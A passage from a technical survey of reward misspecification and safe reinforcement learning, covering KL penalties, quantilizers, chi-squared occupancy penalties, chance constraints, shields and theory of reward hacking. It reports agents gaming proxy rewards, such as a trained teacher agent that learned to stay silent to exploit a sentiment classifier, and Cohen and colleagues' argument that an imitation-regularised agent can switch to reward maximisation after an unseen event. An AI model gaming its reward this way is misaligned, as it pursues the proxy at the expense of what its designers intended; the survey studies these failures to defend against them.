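Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models to see which kind of tail occurs in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, with the larger model, 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

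These tests covered two fairly small reward models and a tiny fraction of possible texts. Light-tailed scores also do not rule out errors that depend on quality. Kwa and his co-authors suspect that such errors are why true quality can fall during training even when the tails are light. The low-divergence policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and training may find others.

A designer can prevent catastrophic Goodhart by capping the reward, but a cap can be a mistake. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, so a trading agent with capped rewards would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

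### A prior that only imitates

Kwa and colleagues consider errors in the reward, but the reference policy can also be wrong, since a base model only predicts how people write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) begins with the asymmetry of KL divergence. If a trusted person never takes a certain action, and a model that imitates her gives it a probability of 0.01, her divergence from the model is only about 0.01. A trained policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person.

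In a situation that never occurred in its data, a careful imitator can't predict with certainty what the person it imitates would do, so it must give some probability to actions that person would never take. Reinforcement learning can then find those actions and make them common.

Cohen and his co-authors prove how small the penalty can be for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the person's behaviour. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its prior probability. For any program that imitates the person well, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event E occurs and then maximises the proxy reward. If E has never occurred, both programs fit the data equally well, so the data don't change their relative probabilities.

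The penalty for switching to reward maximisation therefore depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the event and the reward. If this description added 10 bits to the program, the longer program would be about 1/1,000 as probable as the shorter one, and the penalty for the whole switch would be about 7 nats. A policy that always gives the exploit in the three-reply example has the same divergence. The penalty does not grow with how long the agent continues to misbehave.

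More data helps very little. It rules out events that have happened, but there are always simple events that have not happened yet. As the data grows, the complexity of the simplest such event increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They then tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base model wrote the student's lines. A separate classifier scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent received that score as its reward. An empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, because an ordinary penalty either failed to restrain it or stopped it from learning.

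With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student stayed silent too. The teacher used much of its budget early to establish this pattern. The base model then predicted silence, so continuing the pattern used little more of the budget. The teacher also changed from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all its budget on the same strategy but succeeded only partly. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat teacher 85 per cent of the time and over the 20-nat teacher 89 per cent of the time.

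If a model shows a behaviour in one of every 22,000 conversations, making it show that behaviour every time takes about 10 nats of divergence from the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent throughout such a conversation, so the trained agent was probably further from human behaviour than from the base model. When conversations were longer but the total divergence budget was unchanged, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Designers should therefore limit total divergence rather than divergence per token.

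Silence is a mild failure, and the ideal imitator in the proof is far more capable than any real program. The experiment also leaves one step of the argument untested. The theorem concerns policies that are simple because "maximise the reward" is a short instruction, but silence is simple for reasons other than its high reward.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every model of the person it imitates that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. If one plausible model assigns 0.7 to left and 0.3 to right, and another assigns 0.5 to each, the imitator goes left with probability 0.5 and right with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks a person for help.

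If the plausible set includes the true model of the person, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than she does. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is then within the same divergence of the person, and it can never do what she never does. Requests for help become rare over time. But nobody knows a practical way to approximate this imitator, and its caution may also exclude useful behaviour that is better than a person's.

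### Limiting rare replies and rare states

A KL budget restricts an average, so some replies can still become thousands of times more common. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper presented in 2016, limits the increase for each reply separately. It ranks the reference policy's possible actions by proxy reward and chooses at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that is meant to make money on the stock market but has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

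With q = 0.1, the top tenth in the three-reply example consists of the better reply and the exploit. The quantilizer gives the better reply 99 per cent of the time and the exploit 1 per cent, which no value of β could achieve. Only the ranking by reward matters, so a reward of 10 counts no more than a reward of 2. But with q = 0.001, the quantilizer always gives the exploit.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was, so the average hidden cost can't rise by more than that factor. As *When to use quantilization* explains, the original guarantee assumes that the reward leaves out only costs. If the ordinary reply contains a valuable warning that the reward model ignores, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 loses it completely. Kwa and colleagues' results on heavy tails also apply to this kind of selection. If the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail,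 making q very small brings the average utility back to the reference policy's.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. A quantilizer that chooses ten actions separately, with q = 0.1 each time, can make a particular sequence 10 billion times as probable as it is under the trusted policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a similar problem with KL penalties on actions. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

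They therefore penalise changes in the occupancy measure μ, the share of time the agent spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. They also replace KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ²(μ‖μ₀) = E[μ(s, a) / μ₀(s, a)] − 1

where μ₀ belongs to the reference policy and E is the average over the new policy's states and actions. This uses the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so rare behaviour becomes much more expensive. For the heavy-tailed policies in the earlier table, the KL divergence fell from 0.15 to 0.0003 as the threshold rose, whereas the χ² divergence would rise from about 100,000 to 100 million.

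Their theorem assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ across the states and actions of the reference policy. Then

true gain / σ ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain / σ̃ − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]

where the gains are relative to the reference policy, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under it. If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward has improved. The closer the correlation is to 1, the smaller the penalty needs to be. They also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give such a guarantee in general.

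In the example with three replies, the result depends heavily on the correlation. If the exploit is useless, with a true reward of 0, the correlation is 0.68. With the penalty that the theorem recommends, the policy gives the better reply 80 per cent of the time and the exploit 20 per cent, and the average true reward rises from 0.10 to 0.80. If the exploit is harmful, with a true reward of −10, the correlation is slightly negative and there is no guarantee. A designer could easily miss the negative correlation, because about 60 per cent of samples of 500 replies would contain no exploit. In those samples, the correlation would be 1 and the recommended penalty would be zero.

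Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs; higher is better. For single replies from a language model, penalties on actions and on occupancy are the same, so the RLHF row compares only the two kinds of divergence.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
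| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse caused by optimising the proxy alone. The χ² penalty on occupancy did clearly better than the KL penalty on actions in glucose control and the tomato grid, but only slightly better in RLHF. These comparisons use the penalty size that gave each method its highest true reward, which a designer could not identify without access to the true reward. However, the χ² penalty tended to work over a wider range of sizes.

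The four approaches protect against different errors and rely on different assumptions, as the three-reply example shows.

| Method | Better reply | Exploit | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 5 | 0.12 | 0.007 | Large errors are rare enough under the prior to outweigh their rewards, and the prior itself is trustworthy |
| KL penalty with a pessimistic imitator | Depends on the plausible models | 0 if any plausible model rules it out | A true model of the trusted person is in the plausible set, and someone can answer requests for help |
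| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | The reward leaves out only costs, and ten times the reference policy's average cost is tolerable |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | 0.80 | 0.20 | Proxy and true reward have a positive correlation under the reference policy, including its rare behaviour, and the designer can estimate it |

If the prior gives an exploit some probability, a finite penalty won't reduce that probability to zero. A designer who can't accept even one reply that uses the exploit therefore has to exclude it explicitly.

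## Ruling out forbidden states

Some outcomes are so bad that a designer wants the agent to avoid them regardless of the reward that could follow. She can encode such a prohibition in the reward, in a probability distribution or in a separate constraint. The choice matters because a robot instructed to "never fall down the stairwell" can either stay off the stairs or go down them, depending on how the prohibition is encoded.

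### Penalties that are large enough

The simplest way to forbid a state is to give the agent a large negative reward for entering it. This penalty has to outweigh everything the agent could gain by going there, including an early end to its other penalties. *ROSARL* (2023) shows this with a short chain of states. When the penalty for entering the unsafe state is 1, the best policy goes straight there, because this avoids getting stuck in another state. When the penalty is more than 2, the best policy goes the other way.

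*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out a sufficient penalty from the range of the rewards. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and loses C at every step. Suppose that after a mistake it can put off that state for at most H steps. Until then it earns at most r_max per step, while an agent that stays safe earns at least r_min per step forever. Safe actions are therefore better whenever

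C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the penalty C must exceed 0.1 if H is 10 and 151 if H is 500, because a later failure counts for less after discounting.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that when every action has a fixed result, any penalty above some finite size makes the best policy avoid failure from every state in the viability kernel. The kernel is the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever. A robot sliding towards a stairwell too fast to brake is outside it, and no penalty can keep that robot safe. Calculating the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible, and a huge one can hinder exploration and cause numerical errors. But the paper cites a benchmark in which simple penalties did better than constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm designed for constraints.

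When outcomes are uncertain, a finite penalty determines how much risk an agent will accept in exchange for return. If the penalty for a fall is 1,000, an agent that maximizes expected return accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling whenever it gains more than one unit of return by doing so. The designer has to decide whether that trade-off is right.

### The forbidden stairwell

To avoid choosing a finite penalty for a fall, she can give it a reward of −∞ and leave the delivery robot's other returns unchanged, at −2 for the ramp and 0 for the stairs without a fall.

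Under exact inference, the robot still takes the stairs with probability 0.79, because the calculation conditions on not falling. But half of those attempts end in a fall, so the robot falls in 39 per cent of runs.

With the dynamics held fixed, the value of the stairs is the average of 0 and −∞, which is −∞. Their weight is therefore zero, and the robot always takes the ramp, as the designer wanted. But if the ramp also carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fall, its value is −∞ too, and the formula for the policy divides zero by zero. The robot then cannot choose, even though a fall is 500,000 times as likely on the stairs.

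Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024) state in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* that, with infinite penalties, a solution exists only for states from which the agent can avoid every violation with probability 1. From any other state, every action has an infinite expected penalty. Their example is an energy store that must stay between empty and full. The controller can buy or sell up to a quarter of the capacity per step, and random imbalances never exceed a twentieth of the capacity, so a safe action always exists. If the imbalances followed a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit, every action would carry some risk of violation, and an infinite penalty would make all actions equally bad.

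### Zeros in a probability distribution

A designer can also forbid a move by giving it zero probability. In KL control, for example, the optimal controller never makes a move that has zero probability under the free dynamics. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Matsubara, Gómez and Kappen, 2014) uses such zeros for physically impossible moves. Using them to forbid possible moves is safe only if the controller actually chooses the next state.

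The delivery robot doesn't choose whether it slips. If the designer deletes the fall from its model, taking the stairs appears to succeed every time. The robot then takes the stairs with probability 0.88 and falls in 44 per cent of runs, which is worse than before.

Giving an action zero probability in the reference policy works better, because the agent controls its own actions. The KL penalty for taking that action is infinite, so no finite reward can outweigh it. But this rules out an action rather than a state, so a robot that never takes the stairs can still slip on the ramp. Trained networks also rarely give any action exactly zero probability, which is one reason the pessimistic imitator is cautious.

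In active inference, the designer forbids a state by giving it zero probability in the preference distribution P*. Risk is KL(q‖P*), so any plan with some chance of a fall has infinite risk, and the ramp's one-in-a-million chance causes the same trouble as before. Reversing the order of the two distributions almost removes the ban. If P* gives all its probability to arriving safely, KL(P*‖q) is only log 2, or 0.69, for the stairs, and it is infinite only for a plan that is certain to fail.

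The table gives the probability of taking the stairs under each prohibition, at temperature 1. The last row previews the main alternative, a separate limit on the probability of a fall.

| Prohibition | Ramp completely safe | Ramp with a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 100 for a fall, dynamics fixed | About 10⁻²¹ | About 10⁻²¹ |
| Reward of −∞, exact inference | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Reward of −∞, dynamics fixed | 0 | Undefined |
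| Fall deleted from the model | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Stairs deleted from the reference policy | 0 | 0 |
| Fall given zero preference, KL(q‖P*) | 0 | Undefined |
| Limit of 1 per cent on falls | 0.02 | 0.02 |

### Limiting the probability of failure

A chance constraint replaces "never" with an upper limit ε on the probability of entering a forbidden state. Garrabé and Russo (2022), in *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control*, write it on a line of its own, separate from the cost and the dynamics:

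P(state at step k is safe) ≥ 1 − εₖ

If the limit is a fall on 1 per cent of trips, the robot may take the stairs on one trip in 50, since it falls half the times it uses them. It will take them that often, because they are faster and nothing else discourages a fall. A designer who wants fewer falls has to set a lower limit.

van de Laar, Şenöz and colleagues (2021), in *Chance-Constrained Active Inference*, build such a limit into the agent's planning. The agent first predicts its future states without the constraint. Let Φ be the probability that this prediction gives to the safe region. If 1 − Φ is greater than ε, the program multiplies the probability of every safe state by (1 − ε)/Φ and that of every unsafe state by ε/(1 − Φ). With Φ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, safe states become 1.1 times as probable and unsafe ones a tenth as probable. This corrected distribution serves as a target, and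 the program works backwards through its model to find actions that bring it about.

They tested the method on a simulated drone that had to stay above a height of 1 in a random wind, with ε set at 0.01. A second drone instead had a goal prior, a preferred distribution of heights centred on 2, with 1 per cent of its probability below 1. Each drone flew 10,000 times through a spell of downward wind. The constrained drone's violation rate mostly stayed below 1 per cent, while the goal-driven drone's repeatedly exceeded it.

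The two designs aren't equivalent, because preferring to be safe 99 per cent of the time doesn't make a drone safe that often. The goal-driven drone aims for a height of 2, but wind with a standard deviation of 0.45 pushes it below 1 about 1.3 per cent of the time, whatever the spread of the prior. A drone has to aim for about 2.04 to stay within the 1 per cent limit. The goal-driven drone also flew down whenever it was above 2, whereas the constrained one left its height alone once it was high enough.

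The guarantee depends on accurate information about the drone's dynamics and the wind's average and variance. It also weakens if the designer penalises large movements, because the drone then takes longer to climb back to safety. The limit applies to each step separately, so if violations at different steps were independent, a 1 per cent limit would allow at least one violation in 63 per cent of 100-step flights.

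### Limiting the expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process gives the agent a second number at each step, a cost, alongside the reward. The agent maximises its expected return while keeping its expected total cost at or below a limit d. The usual method turns this limit into a penalty whose size the program adjusts:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J_r(π) − λ [J_c(π) − d]

Here J_r is the expected return, J_c the expected cost and λ the Lagrange multiplier. The program raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below.

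Suppose a fall costs 1 and d is 0.01. The stairs are worth 2 more than the ramp and have an expected cost of 0.5. If λ is below 4, the best policy always takes the stairs, and if λ is above 4, it always takes the ramp. At exactly 4, every mixture of the two is equally good, including taking the stairs one time in 50, the most the limit allows. No fixed penalty therefore reliably produces that mixture, and a program that adjusts λ in small steps can switch back and forth between always taking the stairs and always taking the ramp.

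The constraint holds only on average, so it does not guarantee that any particular run stays within the limit, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A robot that does no damage on 99 trips and 100 units of damage on the next still meets an average limit of 1 unit per trip. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a stricter version, in which the total cost must stay within the limit with probability 1. But if every option carries even a small risk of exceeding the limit, no policy can satisfy this version.

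A limit on expected cost also differs from a chance constraint, although a suitable cost can make the first imply the second, as Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If every time step at the bottom of the stairwell costs 1, the expected cost is at least the probability of a fall, so keeping the expected cost below 0.01 keeps that probability below 0.01 too. However, a robot that falls once in 1,000 trips and lies there for 50 time steps has an expected cost of 0.05, which breaks the cost limit even though its risk of falling is a tenth of what the chance constraint allows.

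### Constrained inference

Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine the cost limit with control as inference. Their method, CVPO, keeps the dynamics fixed and searches only among policies that meet the limit. Each round has two steps. First, the program finds the best action probabilities subject to the cost limit and a limit on KL divergence from the current policy:

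q(a | s) = π_old(a | s) exp{[Q_r(s, a) − λ Q_c(s, a)] / η} / Z(s)

where Q_r and Q_c are the expected return and cost after action a, η is a temperature and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program calculates λ and η by solving a convex optimisation problem, which usually has a single solution, instead of nudging λ up and down. It then trains the policy network to imitate q, with a second KL limit on how far the network may move.

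If a robot starts by choosing between the ramp and the stairs at random, reducing the probability of the stairs to 0.02 requires a λ of 11.8 when η is 1, and a KL divergence of 0.60. If the first KL limit is below 0.60, no permitted policy is safe enough and λ grows without bound. Liu and colleagues assume that the limit always permits a safe enough policy, and they set a generous limit to make this likely. Even then, no finite λ reduces any action's probability to zero, so CVPO makes dangerous actions rare but does not exclude them.

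They also prove a worst-case bound. If the current policy meets the cost limit, the next one exceeds it by at most

[(1 − γ) + γ√(2ε)] δ / (1 − γ)²

where ε is now the second KL limit and δ is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choice of action makes in any state. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.01, the excess can be 1,500 times δ, so the bound alone would reassure few designers.

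In five simulated tasks, small robots had to drive in circles, reach goals or press buttons without leaving a safe zone or hitting obstacles. CVPO met the cost limit more consistently than most of the algorithms it was compared with, earned about as much reward as an unconstrained algorithm, and reached a given level of reward with 100 to 1,000 times fewer total violations. It still committed violations during training, because it learns which actions are unsafe by trying them.

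### Constraints on physical robots

Mestres and colleagues' method can limit the probability of any violation during a whole episode, rather than limiting the risk at each step and letting those risks add up. Each update estimates that probability from N practice runs. It then looks for the policy change closest to the one favoured by the task reward alone, among those that keep the estimated probability under control. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability any excess over the limit stays below the bias of the estimates plus a sampling error that shrinks as N grows. If the first policy is unsafe, the excess decays towards the same level. A designer who wants the original limit to hold exactly can tighten it by that margin.

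They trained policies in simulation and then ran them, without further training, on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone, which flew between waypoints without collisions. The method therefore works on real machines, but without the full guarantee, because the practical version departs from some of the theorem's assumptions. A likely reason is the amount of data the theorem requires. For a policy with 100,000 parameters, a tolerance of 0.01 and gradient estimates between −1 and 1, the formula requires tens of billions of runs for each update.

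### Shields and safety filters

A shield is a separate program that blocks unsafe actions during and after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) constructs one automatically from an abstract model of the environment and a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the robot never enters the stairwell". The shield works with any learning algorithm, and in the paper's tests shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones. Its main drawback is that someone has to supply at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe.

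A safety filter does the same job for continuous actions, such as a steering angle, by replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Lederer, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) allows some risk, because unbounded noise can push almost any system into an unsafe state. Its filter tries to keep the agent within a set of states from which it can stay in the set for another step with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability of staying safe for K steps is then at least (1 − δ)ᴷ. With δ at 0.01, the guaranteed probability is only 0.37 over 100 steps. A guarantee of 0.99 over 1,000 steps needs a δ of about 0.00001.

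The filter measures risk as (1/β) log E[exp(βC)], where C is the future cost and β sets how cautious the filter is. Averaging exponentials of rewards sent the delivery robot down the stairs, but averaging exponentials of costs has the opposite effect because the worst outcome dominates. For costs of 0 and 10 with equal probability, the average is 5, but this measure gives 9.3 when β is 1. The designer has to supply the set of unsafe states and a probability distribution over the possible dynamics.

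*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates the dynamics from data by trying every action in every state of a simulator and calculating a range for each transition probability. The shield assumes the worst values within these ranges. It starts the agent with a violation budget, such as 0.01, and permits only choices whose worst-case expected budget at the next step is no higher than the current budget. If a simulated robot falls on 5 of 10 attempts at the stairs, for example, the 95 per cent range for the probability of a fall is 0.19 to 0.81. The shield assumes 0.81, so with a budget of 0.01 it lets the robot take the stairs on 1.2 per cent of trips. If the true probability is 0.5, the same budget would allow 2 per cent.

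If the true dynamics lie within the ranges, every policy that the shield permits meets the limit. Under mild assumptions, the shield also permits every policy that would be safe under all the dynamics in the ranges. In three simulated environments, including a version of Pacman, the robust shields met their limits, and the agents collected more reward as the ranges narrowed. A shield that used the most likely estimate of each probability often failed when data was limited. The measurements were coarse because each used only 15 episodes. The program couldn't construct a robust shield when it had too few samples.

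*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can learn its task and its safety filter separately and still reach the best policy that the safety constraint allows, so blocking actions need not hold back learning. However, a filter that also blocks harmless actions can reduce the return.

### Why data cannot establish a zero

If a robot takes the ramp 1,000 times without falling, the same 95 per cent method gives a range for the risk of 0 to 0.37 per cent. Lowering the upper end to one in a million takes about 3.7 million trips without a fall, and no finite number of trips lowers it to zero. The common workaround is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do in some of their tests. If that minimum is 1 per cent, the 1,000 safe trips are enough to rule out a fall. But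 a ramp with a one-in-a-million risk breaks the assumption, and the program would classify it as completely safe.

Learned free dynamics have a similar weakness. Matsubara and colleagues train their model on the movements of a robot driven by random commands. If the commands vary too little, the robot visits only a small part of the state space, and if they vary too much, the model includes unrealistic moves. A near-zero probability in such a model can mean that a move is impossible or only that it never occurred in the training data.

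### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

An expert who never enters a place may be avoiding it, or may have had no reason to go there. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, distinguish the two cases by considering what the expert would have done if nothing were forbidden. They assume the reward and the dynamics are known, and they model the expert with the policy from structured variational inference, except that forbidden actions have zero probability. Removing an action makes the remaining ones more probable, so the best constraint rules out as much of the predicted behaviour as possible without ruling out anything the expert did.

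Suppose the van's driver takes the valley road three times, although the direct road has a higher return. With no constraint, each trip has a probability of 0.26. Forbidding the direct road raises this to 0.88, which makes the three trips together 39 times as probable. Forbidding the hill road instead makes them only 1.1 times as probable, because the driver would seldom have used it anyway.

Forbidding both roads makes the trips 57 times as probable, though nothing suggests that the hill road is dangerous. Adding a constraint that no demonstration breaks can never lower the likelihood, so someone has to decide when to stop. In a test with 100 demonstrations on a slippery grid, the gains in likelihood shrank after the fourth constraint. The fifth was still correct, but the sixth was false. It lay at the edge of the area the expert had visited, and the program missed the real constraints beyond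 that area. The method also estimates the expert's tolerance for risk by choosing the lowest limit, consistent with the demonstrations, on the chance of slipping into a forbidden state.

The inferred constraint may not fit another machine. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that this kind of inference recovers both the failures and the states from which failure is inevitable, which lie outside the viability kernel. Which states make failure inevitable depends on the demonstrator's dynamics. For example, a careful driver whose car needs 20 metres to stop from full speed never drives at full speed within 20 metres of a wall. A constraint inferred from this driver would needlessly slow a car with better brakes and fail to protect one with worse brakes.

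### Choosing a method

A designer can work through the options in this order:

1. List the forbidden states, then use the dynamics to find the states from which the agent can no longer avoid them.
2. If the agent can avoid all of these with certainty, block every action that might lead to one. A reward of −∞ also works if the dynamics stay fixed, but not with exact inference.
3. If every option carries some risk, limit the probability of failure over the whole run. A limit on each step has to be far lower to give the same protection.
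4. If small amounts of harm are tolerable and add up, as with wear on a machine, limit the expected cost.
5. If the dynamics are unknown, collect data in a simulator, plan for the worst dynamics that fit it, and write down the smallest risk that the data could have missed.
6. If neither a model nor a simulator is available, use a finite penalty and treat it as a price for risk, not as a ban.

The designer must still list the forbidden states. Demonstrations can supply part of the list, but only for places where an expert had some reason to go. The agent must also recognise a forbidden state when it meets one. If a robot's vision system misclassifies a stairwell as dark carpet on one approach in 1,000, the shield treats the stairwell as floor on those approaches, and a limit of one fall in a million gives no protection. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, the classifier could mistake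 lava for the target, and such an error would mislead a shield in the same way.

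## Checking whether the agent is gaming the specification

A shield or a cost limit protects only against failures that the designer has listed. To find the others, she has to compare what the trained agent does with what she wanted it to do. Proxies that no agent can game hardly ever exist, so she can rarely skip this comparison.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward and an intended reward hackable if some policy has a higher expected return than another under the proxy but a lower one under the intended reward. A tie under either reward doesn't count. The definition covers every pair of available policies because nobody can reliably predict which ones training will find.

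Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, it never scores one set of rooms above another when the owner prefers the second. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms.

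Even the first proxy is safe only if the robot's choices are deterministic. If the robot can also act at random, it could clean only the attic on half of all days, which is worth 0.5 under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen every day is worth 0 under the proxy and 1 to the owner, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

The main theorem generalises this. If every stochastic policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the intended reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

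A short argument proves this for agents that can choose randomly between two policies at the start and follow the chosen one for the whole run. Suppose the two rewards agree on the best and worst policies, and rescale both rewards so that the best policy has value 1 and the worst has value 0. Suppose another policy has value 0.4 under the proxy and 0.6 under the intended reward. An agent that follows the best policy with probability 0.5, and otherwise the worst, has value 0.5 under both rewards, so it does better than the other policy under the proxy but worse under the intended reward. To rule out every such reversal, the rescaled rewards must agree on the value of every policy. For policies that make a new choice in each state, the proof instead uses the fact that expected return is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state.

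Considering only good policies doesn't help, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies within a fixed distance of the best proxy return. It covers the set of all nearly deterministic policies too. If the agent has only a finite list of policies, a proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the intended reward always exists, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added that condition. But the existence proof builds this proxy from the intended reward, which the designer doesn't have.

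The standard is strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. A policy that scores badly on the proxy but would delight the designer also makes the pair hackable, even though training is unlikely to find it. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover how to solve climate change. Laidlaw and colleagues consider the definition too restrictive for practical use, so they assume only a correlation between the two rewards. The theorem is better read as a reason to test policies than as a prediction that they will fail. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

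### How often optimisation goes too far

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often training on a proxy eventually lowers the return on the intended reward. They used small grids, cliffs, trees and random environments. In each, they drew two random rewards, treated one as the intended reward and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies. They then optimised each proxy increasingly strongly. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the return on the intended reward ended below its peak.

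One of their two optimisers was maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, adjusted through its temperature, so the result applies directly to control as inference. The van example shows the effect on a small scale. Suppose the direct road passes a school, and the designer would have subtracted 2 from that road's return if she had thought of the school. The road's intended return is then −3, while the valley and hill roads stay at −2 and −4.

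| Temperature | Average proxy return | Average intended return |
|---|---|---|
| Very high (all roads equally likely) | −2.33 | −3.00 |
| 2 | −1.70 | −2.79 |
| 1 | −1.36 | −2.78 |
| 0.5 | −1.13 | −2.88 |
| Near 0 | −1.00 | −3.00 |

The proxy return increases with each row of the table. The intended return peaks at a temperature slightly above 1, then falls back to its value in the first row.

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why the intended return can fall during training on a proxy reward. They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in which its return increases. Training first moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the intended return if the angle between the two rewards' directions is less than 90 degrees. When training reaches a face of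 the solid, it has to continue along that face, which may lower the intended return.

This gives a rule for when to stop training. Let θ be the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the intended reward. If training is moving at an angle φ to the proxy, its angle to the intended reward could be as large as φ + θ, and the intended return can fall only if this sum exceeds 90 degrees. The designer should therefore stop once the proxy return grows, per unit of movement, at less than sin θ times its fastest possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is half the fastest rate.

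The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it also lowered the reward by 10 to 44 per cent on average, depending on the environment. If the real angle is larger than θ, the result can be as bad as with no rule. The most direct way to estimate the angle is to measure the intended reward by an expensive method, such as expert judgement.

### What a change of formulation can alter

These results still apply when the reward is called a likelihood or a preference. Control as inference uses a reward, and its policies give every action a nonzero probability. Skalse and colleagues' theorem covers the set of all such policies. RCE and cross-entropy planning still maximise an expected reward.

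Expected free energy is harder to analyze because it is not linear in the visit counts, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* contains an argument that does not need linearity. If a small change to a policy raises one score and lowers another, the two scores rank the old and new policies in opposite orders. This is true of any smooth score, and two expected free energies with different preference distributions will normally allow such a change.

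The same paper applies the argument to errors in an agent's model of the world. If all stochastic policies are available, a wrong model nearly always ranks some policy above another that is better in reality. Even with a finite list of policies, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy do not guarantee a safe model. A correct preference distribution therefore can't protect a delivery robot whose model leaves out the fall. The paper proposes tolerating small reversals and limiting how far ahead the agent plans, because errors in the model build up with each step.

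Some formulations do change the theorem's assumptions:

- An agent that only imitates a trusted policy has no proxy return to maximise.
- A KL penalty or a quantilizer limits how far the agent optimises. Reversals remain possible among the policies within its reach, but under suitable conditions they do less damage.
- A shield removes policies altogether. The theorem still applies to those that remain, so the robot may game its delivery score, but it can't do so by way of the stairwell.
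- Worst-case planning over many candidate rewards replaces the single proxy. Karwowski and colleagues show how to find the policy with the best worst case over all rewards within the angle θ.

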